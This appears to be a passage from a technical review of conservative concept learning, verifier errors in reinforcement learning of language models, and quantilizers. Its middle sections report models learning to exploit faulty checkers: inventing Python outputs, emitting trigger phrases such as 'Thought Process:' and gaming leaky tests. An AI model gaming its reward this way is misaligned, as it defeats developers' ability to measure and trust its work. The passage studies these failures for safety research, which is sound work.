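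The two disagree mainly about whether anyone can build a good enough judge. With such a judge, a high cost ratio becomes useful, because false inclusions turn up in the training data and the system learns from them. Random checks would still give little protection against a single disastrous burrito among the unexamined 99%.

### Screwdrivers

MIRI's agenda uses a screwdriver as its example instead of a burrito. The system gets detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its task is to make a new screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues want a fairly average one. The simplest concept might allow an extremely tiny screwdriver, which could be cheaper and easier to produce. The smallest possible concept would accept only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and the system might report that it can't make any because it can't copy one to the precision of the scan.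 A conservative concept is somewhere between the two.

To make a screwdriver from examples, a system could train an ordinary classifier and make whatever it scores highest, but this search finds the edge cases that the training data leave out. Alternatively, one network could make screwdrivers while another tries to tell them apart from the real ones, and the first would improve until the second failed. That may demand too much, because a system can often detect differences that it can't remove, such as when it lacks the exact shades of paint in the examples.

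Another option is to reduce each screwdriver to a few important features and make new ones that match the examples only in those features. This would solve the paint problem, but the program that extracts the features may miss some differences, so that a weird object seems to match. The agenda also suggests defining the concept as everything that is unambiguously a screwdriver. This resembles applying the 0.99 threshold to a mixture of rules, and it also depends on which rules the system considers.

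Taylor and colleagues leave open whether "conservative" refers to a single property. People can recognise that a tiny screwdriver is strange and an average one is not, but that judgment may not correspond to any general measure a learner could use.

### Penalising volume

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has proposed such a measure. An ordinary classifier that separates cats from everything else divides all possible images into two huge regions, and the cat region contains far more than cats. Turner would add a term to the training loss that grows with the share of possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any known class, so that most inputs end up as "unknown". He would keep the usual complexity penalty to stop the classifier from drawing a contorted boundary around individual training examples.

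Unlike the penalty of 100, this term can distinguish between rules that make no training errors. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, "odd" accepts 50%, "odd from 3 to 19" accepts 9% and the list of four accepts 4%. Suppose each of these rules takes eight bits more to describe than the one before it (leaving out the primes). "Odd from 3 to 19" then has the lowest total if each percentage point of volume adds between about 0.2 and 1.6 bits to the total. Below that range "odd" has the lowest total, and above it the list does.

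But the result depends on what counts as a possible input. If the numbers run to 1,000, the shares become 50%, 0.9% and 0.4%, and the upper limit rises from 1.6 bits to 16. A penalty of 5 bits per percentage point would select the list with the original range and "odd from 3 to 19" with the larger one, although the examples are the same. The penalty also differs from the cost of error in the threshold rule, because it is the same for a harmless false inclusion as for a fatal one and applies to correct inclusions too.

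Measuring the volume is difficult as well. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, one can calculate it directly from the tests. For a neural network one would have to try the inputs, and even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256 to the power of 784 possible versions, a number with about 1,900 digits. Random sampling would produce almost nothing but noise. Turner prefers to compress the images into a much smaller set of numbers and estimate the volume there. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a region is close to its surface, so locating the surface would be enough. The work still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Turner acknowledges that the proposal may be intractable. He suggests trying it first on input spaces small enough to count in full.

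A narrow concept in this sense may also be narrow in the wrong directions. Less than a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill a person, and a milligram is about three millionths of a 300-gram burrito. Replacing the beef with beans changes the burrito far more. A concept that stays physically close to five beef burritos could therefore reject the bean burrito and accept the poisoned one. To prevent this, the system needs to measure closeness by features that make poison stand out, and choosing those features requires some of the knowledge that the examples were supposed to supply. (Taylor's quantilizers try to limit every possible cost at once, without measuring how narrow a concept is.)

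Yudkowsky's article suggests a partial solution, in which the system is conservative about its methods too. A system that buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them is less likely to produce a poisonous burrito than one that assembles it with tiny machines, even if neither has a concept of poison. Familiar methods are not always safe, though. Arbital also describes a system that learns its goal from examples of smiling people. A simple concept of a smile might lead it to fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, while a conservative planner might give people existing drugs such as heroin. Yudkowsky says only that the second outcome is closer to what people wanted. The system would also still use some other standard, such as price, to choose among the cases its concept accepts, and a powerful search might find the one dangerous case among them.

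### What a narrow concept rules out

A conservative system can refuse to make things that belong to the category. With the first set of probabilities above, it refuses 9 and 15, although it assigns each a 90% chance of belonging. It also refuses every odd number above 19, each of which it assigns a 70% chance. At a cost ratio of 100 these refusals are correct, but if the category is "odd numbers", the system will never produce most of it. Likewise, a system trained on 10,000 ordinary screwdrivers might refuse to make the very small kind that watchmakers use.

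How much a false exclusion matters depends on what else the system can make. Someone who wants lunch loses little if the system refuses a bean burrito and makes a beef one, but gets no lunch if it refuses every burrito it could make. The cost of a false exclusion therefore rises as the alternatives disappear, whereas the threshold rule treats it as a fixed property of the rejected case. A system that must make only one good instance can use a very high threshold, provided that something still passes.

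For some goals, the classifier may reject every option. Taylor and colleagues begin their agenda with the example of an AI system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. No existing treatment cures it, so a cure would differ from every earlier treatment in the respect that matters most. A system that accepted only treatments resembling the known ones could reject a cure for that reason.

For such cases, Yudkowsky suggests letting the system propose an unusual step and flag it for the user to check. A false exclusion then takes up some of the user's time instead of making the whole project fail. However, the user has to judge the step without any close examples, and may not notice what is wrong with it.

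## Success checkers used as rewards: when training seeks out the errors

In the burrito problem, the system chooses which cases its goal classifier will judge. In reinforcement learning, this selection happens thousands of times. A model produces attempts, the classifier accepts some of them, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more frequent. If the classifier accepts some kind of failure, training can make that failure more frequent too. The error rate a developer measured before training may then be a poor guide to the rate afterward.

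### From robots to language models

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained robot arms on tasks such as draping a cloth over a box. They trained a classifier on images of successful outcomes and, in place of a hand-written reward, rewarded the robot for reaching states that the classifier accepted. If the classifier stayed fixed, the robot could learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly accepted. They therefore kept retraining the classifier, using states the robot had reached as examples of failure, and had a person label a few of the states that the classifier rated most highly. The retraining supplies some of the counterexamples that the burrito learner lacked.

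Later systems used vision-language models to score how well a video matches a written instruction. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that agents trained on such scores often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. They also found that rewarding a wrong trajectory did more damage than failing to reward a right one.

In language models, the goal classifier is usually a *verifier*, an automatic checker whose verdict serves as the reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It may compare a final answer with a reference, run a program on test inputs, or use another language model as a judge. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's score is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average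 reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each rejected answer scores −0.58. Each accepted answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, whether or not it is actually correct, and training makes the model more likely to produce it again.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Checkers that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules mostly make false exclusions, such as rejecting 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Test suites for programs mostly make false inclusions, because a few inputs cannot expose every bug. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too much, and some approve a response that is just a colon. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

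### Sampling until something passes

The simplest way to optimise against a verifier is to have the model keep writing answers to a question until one passes, which requires no training. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. Of 1,000 answers, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability 100/145, or 0.69, and further sampling can't raise that probability.

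Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove the general result. When b is 0, accuracy cannot exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) a),

however many answers the model draws. When a is 0, false exclusions only slow progress. If the verifier rejects half the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, each draw succeeds with probability 0.05, and the chance of at least one success in 100 draws is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

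The table gives the probability of ending up with a correct answer when p is 0.1, counting it as a failure if nothing passes.

| Answers drawn | a = 0.05, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0.5 | a = 0.05, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The verifier with only false inclusions gives better results than the one with only false exclusions up to 21 draws, and worse results from 22 draws on. Which error is worse therefore depends on the amount of search.

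The last column shows that false exclusions also lower the ceiling once the verifier makes any false inclusions. By Bayes' theorem, the ceiling is p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a). Expressed as odds, it equals the odds that an unchecked answer is correct, multiplied by (1 − b)/a. A stricter verifier therefore raises the ceiling only if it reduces false inclusions by a larger proportion than correct acceptances. A stricter threshold that halves both leaves the ceiling at 0.69 and doubles the number of draws needed to reach it.

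The ceiling is also lower for harder questions. With p at 0.01, the first verifier's ceiling drops from 0.69 to 0.17. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in programming problems. They let models resample until a program passed the original tests, then checked it against a much larger set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

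Stroebl and colleagues also penalized errors. A correct program earned 1, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8, and a problem with no passing program scored 0. By the threshold rule, if the loss is 4, a program should be used only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.8. If that probability has a ceiling of 0.69, no accepted program reaches the threshold, and the best number of attempts is zero. They found cases where zero was best. In others the best number was finite, often below 10, because problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

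The same limit appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted at different sample sizes, and that false positives were more common on harder problem sets.

### Training on a faulty verifier

Unlike resampling, training changes p. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while a stays at 0.05, the ceiling rises from 0.69 to 0.95. A verifier that would limit a search might therefore still be good enough to train on, provided its error rates don't change as the model does.

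Several papers have tested this. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) added random errors to the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added both random errors and errors that depended on an answer's format. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors that a model could learn to trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead used the errors of an existing test suite.

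| Study | Errors | Model and task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random, at various rates | 3 billion parameters, Python programs | Accuracy rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reversal of all the test results for a question | 8 billion parameters, short Python problems | Within 1 point of error-free training at rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30% |
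| Cai and colleagues | a = 0.2, b = 0.05 or 0.45 depending on format | 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | Average accuracy of 17.6%, against 20.3% before training |
| Egashira and colleagues | Any answer containing "python" passes | 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, arithmetic | Collapse to almost no correct answers |
| Zhang | Existing tests that accept some wrong programs | 1.5 billion parameters, short Python problems | 0.20 points below training on stronger tests |

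### Random errors mostly cost time

An error is random, in the sense these studies use, if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. The same wrong answer may pass today and fail tomorrow. As long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones, training favours them on average. Rad and colleagues express this with the quantity J = 1 − a − b, the gap between the two acceptance rates. If w is the share of wrong answers, their simplified model of training gives

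rate of change of w = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, w falls towards zero, whatever the mixture of errors. When J is negative, w rises towards one. The amount of noise affects how long this takes, but not where it ends.

Swapping the two error rates leaves J unchanged but changes σ. Take two verifiers with J = 0.6, one with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 and the other with the rates swapped. When nearly all answers are wrong, σ is close to √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.46 for the first verifier and 0.30 for the second, so learning is about 1.5 times as fast with the second. When nearly all answers are correct, σ is close to √(b(1 − b)), and learning is faster with the first. In this model, false inclusions slow learning at the start of training, while false exclusions slow it near the end.

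That could explain a small difference in the experiments. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, training reached a score of 16.0 when most errors were false exclusions and 14.6 when most were false inclusions, compared with 20.8 without errors. Most answers were wrong throughout, and the training budget was fixed.

Plesner and colleagues compared the two errors directly by varying their rates separately, in 25 combinations from 5% to 50%, and found little general asymmetry. With 5% false exclusions and 50% false inclusions, the best score was 0.878, and with the rates swapped it was 0.896. With 15% false exclusions and 50% false inclusions, it was 0.886, and swapping the rates lowered it to 0.860. But the design could hardly have shown an asymmetry. For each group of answers, one random draw decided whether every passed test became a failure, and another decided whether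 every failed test became a pass. If only one of these happened, all the answers got the same reward and the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, as the paper points out. All but one of the combinations also had only a single run. The results are therefore no evidence that the two errors are equally harmful.

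The main experiment gives stronger evidence that training tolerates noise, though it is still uncertain. At a 20% noise rate, the 95% interval for the difference from error-free training ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Reversing a whole group's results also does less harm than reversing individual ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with whole-group reversals at a 10% rate, and 0.864 with individual reversals at the same rate.

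A developer who knows the checker's error rates can correct for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and b is the share of correct answers it rejects. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so their average rewards are 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues also derive a correction that requires only b, which a developer can estimate by having a second verifier recheck some of the rejected answers. In the experiment with format-dependent errors, the two corrections raised average accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2% and 31.9%.

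That experiment also shows that a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement. J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, so the simple theory predicts slow improvement, yet the uncorrected model finished below its starting point. The verifier always gave the same text the same verdict, so its mistakes did not average out over repeated answers. Because both kinds of error were present, the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

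### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, and the model may learn to produce or avoid that feature. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums whose right answers they could always calculate, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an error-free verifier, their models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

Systematic false exclusions did surprisingly little harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and kept learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first excluded nearly all the correct answers. One model switched to Chinese, the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But a model cannot avoid an error that covers every answer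 to a certain kind of question, so it learns nothing from those questions.

False inclusions had more varied effects. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to correct, the models soon learned to produce them. After about 50 training steps, nearly every wrong answer passed, and progress stopped because nearly all the rewards were the same. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and mostly continued with sound arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for error-free training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code, which was never run, and then make up an output.

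The verifier's rule treated the two words the same way, but they belonged to different habits. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging how much better or worse the answers containing a trigger are than other answers to the same question. A frequent trigger tends to cause collapse if its average is negative, because the reward strengthens a habit that produces wrong answers, and a plateau if its average is positive. A rare trigger with a negative average usually fades before the model learns to exploit it.

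A verifier's starting error rate does not predict the outcome of training. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the truth, while another accepted them only on one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers. A developer who chose between them by counting the wrong answers each accepted in a sample would have picked the more damaging one.

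These triggers were artificial, but similar failures occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Leaky tests in existing code

Zhang studied checker errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a standard collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and wrong programs sometimes pass them all. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 problems with either the original or the extended tests as the reward, using five random seeds and 400 steps for each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing its method and criterion for success before the results were known.

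After training, both versions attempted 292 new problems, and their programs were graded with the extra tests. The version trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the limit for a negligible loss. During training, however, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward, so the leak inflated the apparent progress much more than it harmed the model.

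Zhang then checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and verified only 1,342 of them (47.57%) as wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%), partly because many of the errors came from the same problems. The figure also started at 68.84% and fell as the rules for excusing a program became more complete. In two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%. Counting every program that failed an extra test as a false inclusion would have roughly doubled the number of errors.

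These errors did little harm because the model had no single trick that worked on many problems, unlike in the arithmetic experiment, where one word could ruin a model. Each leaky test suite accepted its own bugs, and samples from the untrained model already contained the same kinds of wrong output. Training did not make the false inclusions noticeably more common. They were about 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Checking just 16 samples per problem from the untrained model predicted well which problems would leak.

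The result covers small models and short training runs. A more capable model might find a general exploit that these models never tried, such as tampering with the test program. The average may also hide worse performance on some kinds of problems. On new problems whose own tests leaked, the version trained on the original tests was 1.60 points behind, but this finding was also exploratory and did not clearly replicate in the other model families.

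### What the training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers cannot, in general, detect accepted errors during training from signals such as a sudden jump in reward. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer, so its only errors are false inclusions. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every answer it accepts is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. The verdicts are the same in both, so the rewards, the updates and the model's later answers have the same probabilities. Any alarm based on this record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

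Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help to identify them, because the same record is compatible with different choices of which ones are wrong. A rule that uses only the record also can't guarantee that it will reduce the wrong answers while preserving the correct ones. If an update achieves this, the same update would reduce the correct answers and preserve the wrong ones if the two groups were reversed.

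The proof allows every assignment of correctness that fits the verdicts, including very strange ones. A person who reads the transcripts can see that the arithmetic model is inventing Python outputs, but that person is using knowledge of arithmetic, which comes from outside the record. In practice, logging more of the same verdicts can't replace an independent check.

Moya and colleagues add such a check by auditing accepted answers to see whether they are correct. Making the audited errors less likely could also suppress correct answers that resemble them, so their correction removes the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the correction makes accepted errors rarer without affecting the acceptance rate, accepted correct answers must become more common.

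They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing about a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

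Partial audits worked well in this experiment because the error was common and always took the same form. Partial audits, like Christiano's random checks on burritos, would give little protection against a rare, disastrous error. The audits were also always right, which is harder to arrange when the task is too hard for the auditor.

Where audits are too expensive, a developer can at least stop treating a verifier's acceptance as proof that an answer is correct. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured verifiers whose rejections were 96% to 100% right, while 20% to 78% of the answers they accepted were wrong. A failed test shows that a program is faulty, but a program can pass its tests and still have a fault they missed. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. Averaged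 over five benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 52.9% of problems, compared with 48.9% after standard training and 46.9% before training. Someone still has to pick the correct answer out of the 16, and the original verifier is no better at that than before.

### A cost ratio that changes with optimisation

The cost of a false inclusion is an input to the threshold rule. When the classifier serves as a reward, that cost includes the error's effect on later attempts. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 answers from an untrained model and finds ten wrong ones that pass because they contain a certain phrase. If a false inclusion seems about as bad as a false exclusion, the cost ratio is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. But if training spreads the phrase to every answer, those ten errors become 1,000. Counting the later errors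 multiplies the cost of each original error by 100 and raises the threshold to 0.99.

For Zhang's leaky tests the multiplier would be close to 1, because the false inclusions hardly spread. So developers can't fix the problem by multiplying every ratio by a standard safety factor. The right factor depends on whether the model can reproduce the error, whether the habit behind it helps or hurts the real task, and how long training continues. False exclusions can become rarer during training, as they did when the models stopped answering in English. A ratio set on a fixed sample of answers can therefore be wrong even if everyone agrees on how bad each error is.

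A higher threshold may not help either. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary answers score at least 0.99 and that 990 of them are correct, as good calibration requires. If training makes answers like the ten wrong ones 99 times as common and leaves the rest unchanged, half the answers with that score will be wrong. The classifier still gives each answer the same score, but its scores are no longer calibrated for the answers the model now gives. Raising the threshold to 0.999 removes the problem only if the wrong answers score lower than the correct ones, and training increases the share of any errors that still pass.

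Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the reward. Egashira and colleagues found that occasionally using a perfect verifier can also repair some of the damage. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger.

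## Quantilizers: limiting every possible cost at once

The threshold rule needs a cost for each kind of error, but nobody can estimate the cost of a harm they haven't thought of. Jessica Taylor (2015), in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, proposed avoiding these estimates by keeping the system close to a *base distribution*, which lists ordinary actions and how often people take them. If the system doesn't take any action much more often than people do, it can't do much more harm on average than they do, whatever the harm turns out to be. So if people's ordinary actions rarely do harm, the system will do little harm on average too.

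### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor's system makes burritos by arranging atoms. It has scans of good burritos but none of rejected ones. From these scans it learns a distribution b, which gives the probability of each possible arrangement. Making a burrito from an arrangement drawn at random from b would be about as safe as cooking another one in the usual way.

However, the machine may be unable to make most of these burritos. Taylor warns that it may be dangerous to solve this by drawing from b but keeping only burritos the machine can make. If the only feasible burritos contain harmful nanomachines, the system is certain to make one, because b gives every arrangement some probability, however small.

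Taylor therefore measures how far the new distribution, f, departs from b. If one in eight burritos drawn from b is feasible, keeping only those makes each of them eight times as probable, which is 3 bits of unnaturalness. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of k, the largest value of f(x)/b(x) for any burrito x.

Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which may be zero but never negative. Since f(x) is at most k × b(x) for every burrito,

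Σ f(x) c(x) ≤ k × Σ b(x) c(x).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most k times that of the base distribution. This is true for every possible cost function, so it covers poison, radioactivity and harms nobody has imagined. But the bound is useful only if the base cost is very small. At 20 bits, k is about a million, so a disaster caused by one in a billion ordinary burritos could be caused by one in a thousand of the quantilizer's.

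### Choosing from the top of the base distribution

A limit on k doesn't determine which of the permitted actions to prefer. A *q-quantilizer* ranks actions by a score, keeps the top-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. Each action is then at most 1/q times as probable as in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* explains that a 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. When q is 1, the system imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it picks the action with the highest score.

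Suppose the kitchen robot takes its base distribution from how people clean, and its score from a goal classifier that gives an empty kitchen the highest score. One person thinks the only cost the score leaves out is the loss of the crockery, and another thinks it is the fumes from bleach.

| Action | Share of base distribution | Score | Cost if only crockery matters | Cost if only fumes matter | Probability for a 0.1-quantilizer |
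|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the worktops | 60% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wipe and mop | 25% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Scrub everything with soap | 10% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Clean with bleach | 4% | 9 | 0 | 5 | 40% |
| Throw out the crockery | 1% | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10% |

Whichever person is right, people's own cleaning has an average score of 6.01 and an expected cost of 0.2, while the quantilizer has an average score of 8.6 and an expected cost of 2. A robot that maximised the score would always throw out the crockery. The cost of that is 0 if only fumes matter, but 20 if the crockery does, which is 100 times the expected cost of people's own cleaning.

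If these were the only two possible costs, the robot should always scrub with soap, which is harmless whichever person is right. The quantilizer doesn't take this into account. It guards equally against costs that neither person has mentioned, such as soap ruining the worktops.

### Why a quantilizer is optimal

If a system must keep its expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every possible cost function, it can't make any action more than 1/q times as probable as in the base distribution. Otherwise, its expected cost would exceed the limit under a cost function that penalized only that action. For example, a robot that used bleach half the time would use it 12.5 times as often as people do. If only fumes matter, its expected cost would be 2.5, above the limit of 2.

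A q-quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under this cap. It gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Always scrubbing with soap also satisfies a cap of 10, since people do it 10% of the time, but it scores 8 instead of the quantilizer's 8.6.

The proof covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a quantilizer is the best choice for someone who knows something about the costs.

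### Paralysis and repetition

The cap applies equally to harmless and disastrous inventions. If people use a method once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer uses it at most once in 100,000, even if it is the best method available. Taylor pointed out that any new way of making burritos will produce ones that the old methods were unlikely to produce, so the system might be able to do little more than copy its examples. Taylor saw no clear solution, because the system would need some way to tell which departures from those examples are safe.

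A smaller q allows more unusual actions, but it weakens the bound by the same factor. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is therefore more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. A quantilizer with a small q also takes a lot of computation, since finding an action in the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly argues that when language models write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, strong pressure to stay near the base distribution can make them too conservative to benefit from the extra computing power.

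Repeated choices weaken the bound further. In one of Taylor's examples, a system plays two games and in each names a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers scoring more. The base distribution is uniform and q is one eighth. If the system quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are above 0.875, which happens one time in 64 under the base distribution. If all the harm comes from such pairs, the expected cost is 64 times the base cost. If the system instead quantilizes the pair as a single choice, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the multiplier is only 8. With ten separate choices, the multiplier could exceed a billion, so to keep the original bound the system would have to treat everything it ever does as one choice.

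The multiplier stays at 1/q if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each choice. But Taylor shows that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, with a base probability of 50% for each. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as software. If the program is certain to make trades that encode a hostile AI system, each trade is only twice as probable as under the base distribution, so the additive bound would allow the cost to double at most. But the whole sequence is 2 to the power of a million times as probable. Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't produce this sequence, but a system that relied only on the additive bound could.

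Something similar could happen with burritos. A large batch drawn from the same distribution f would reveal much about f, and Taylor worries that f itself could carry a dangerous message. One possible remedy is to also limit how unnatural the process that chooses f can be.

### Harm in ordinary actions, and benefits that the bound ignores

A quantilizer is safe only if the ordinary behaviour it imitates has a low expected cost, and butterfly effects may make that cost high. Suppose half of all burritos eventually lead to a million dollars' worth of good, and the other half to a million dollars' worth of harm. The good and harm cancel on average, but the expected cost of a burrito is $500,000 because only harm counts as cost. A system with one bit of unnaturalness could make only the harmful burritos. This would eliminate all the benefit while only doubling the expected cost to $1 million,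 which the bound permits.

This could happen only if the system's choices were correlated with the distant effects. Taylor hoped to limit how far a computation of bounded size could exploit such correlations. A reader suggested comparing the predicted future with and without each burrito. If the two futures differed greatly for only a few burritos, the system would avoid those.

Another reader objected that bounding loss does not bound regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. Suppose people who wipe the worktops sometimes notice a gas leak. The 0.1-quantilizer above never wipes the worktops, so it would never find the leak. This is no worse than doing nothing, but it could be far worse than ordinary cleaning. The reader thought the real reason to use a quantilizer was the expectation, which no theorem guarantees, that extreme actions are often disastrous and most quantilized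 ones are not.

### The radioactive burrito

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described a case in which the examples share an accidental feature. Cosmic rays have raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in all the ingredients of the example burritos. The system learns that burritos are radioactive. By the time it makes its own, the radiation has faded, so every burrito it can make has zero probability under b and therefore infinite unnaturalness.

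The developers might respond by giving the system more options. Some of the examples contained bits of tin foil, so b allows a little metal. The system could then fill a burrito with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon atoms until the proportion of carbon-14 is right. Adding these burritos to the feasible set lowers its measured unnaturalness, although they are far stranger than normal ones.

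Taylor asked whether burritos full of nanomachines wouldn't also be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but replied that b assigns them some probability and assigns normal burritos none. A system with a strict limit on k would probably produce neither. The example is more troubling for developers who widen the options until the system produces something, because worse burritos can score better on the measure.

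### When quantilizing has the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits an action's true value into its score and a hidden part the score leaves out. Carey assumes that the hidden part averages at least −h under the base distribution, because people who demonstrate a task may forget to mention a danger but will usually avoid it themselves. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

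| Possible hidden value of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average score − h/q |
| Never below −c, but with no upper limit | Imitate people or maximise the score | Base distribution's average score − h, or highest score − c |
| No limit in either direction | Imitate people | Base distribution's average score − h |

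Only the top row favours a quantilizer. It requires that the score never undervalues an action, which rules out the gas leak. (Carey also allows a fixed positive limit in place of 0, which lowers the guarantee.)

In the kitchen example, h is 0.2 if scores and costs are in the same units. Imitating people then guarantees an average value of 5.81, and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 6.6. The best choice is q = 0.15, which guarantees 7.07. If h were above 1.01, no quantilizer would have a better guarantee than imitation.

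So a developer still needs to estimate the average hidden cost of familiar behaviour to choose q, but doesn't need a separate estimate for every novel action. People may be able to judge this average from experience, at least for harms common enough to notice.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games with misleading scores. The systems learned from recordings of human play, and the quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring recordings. In one game, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise this score leaned forward and fell over.

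The quantilizers achieved a better true result than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game in which the hidden part had an upper limit and the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the systems only approximated true quantilizers, because they had to learn from a limited number of recordings.

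### Limiting an average instead

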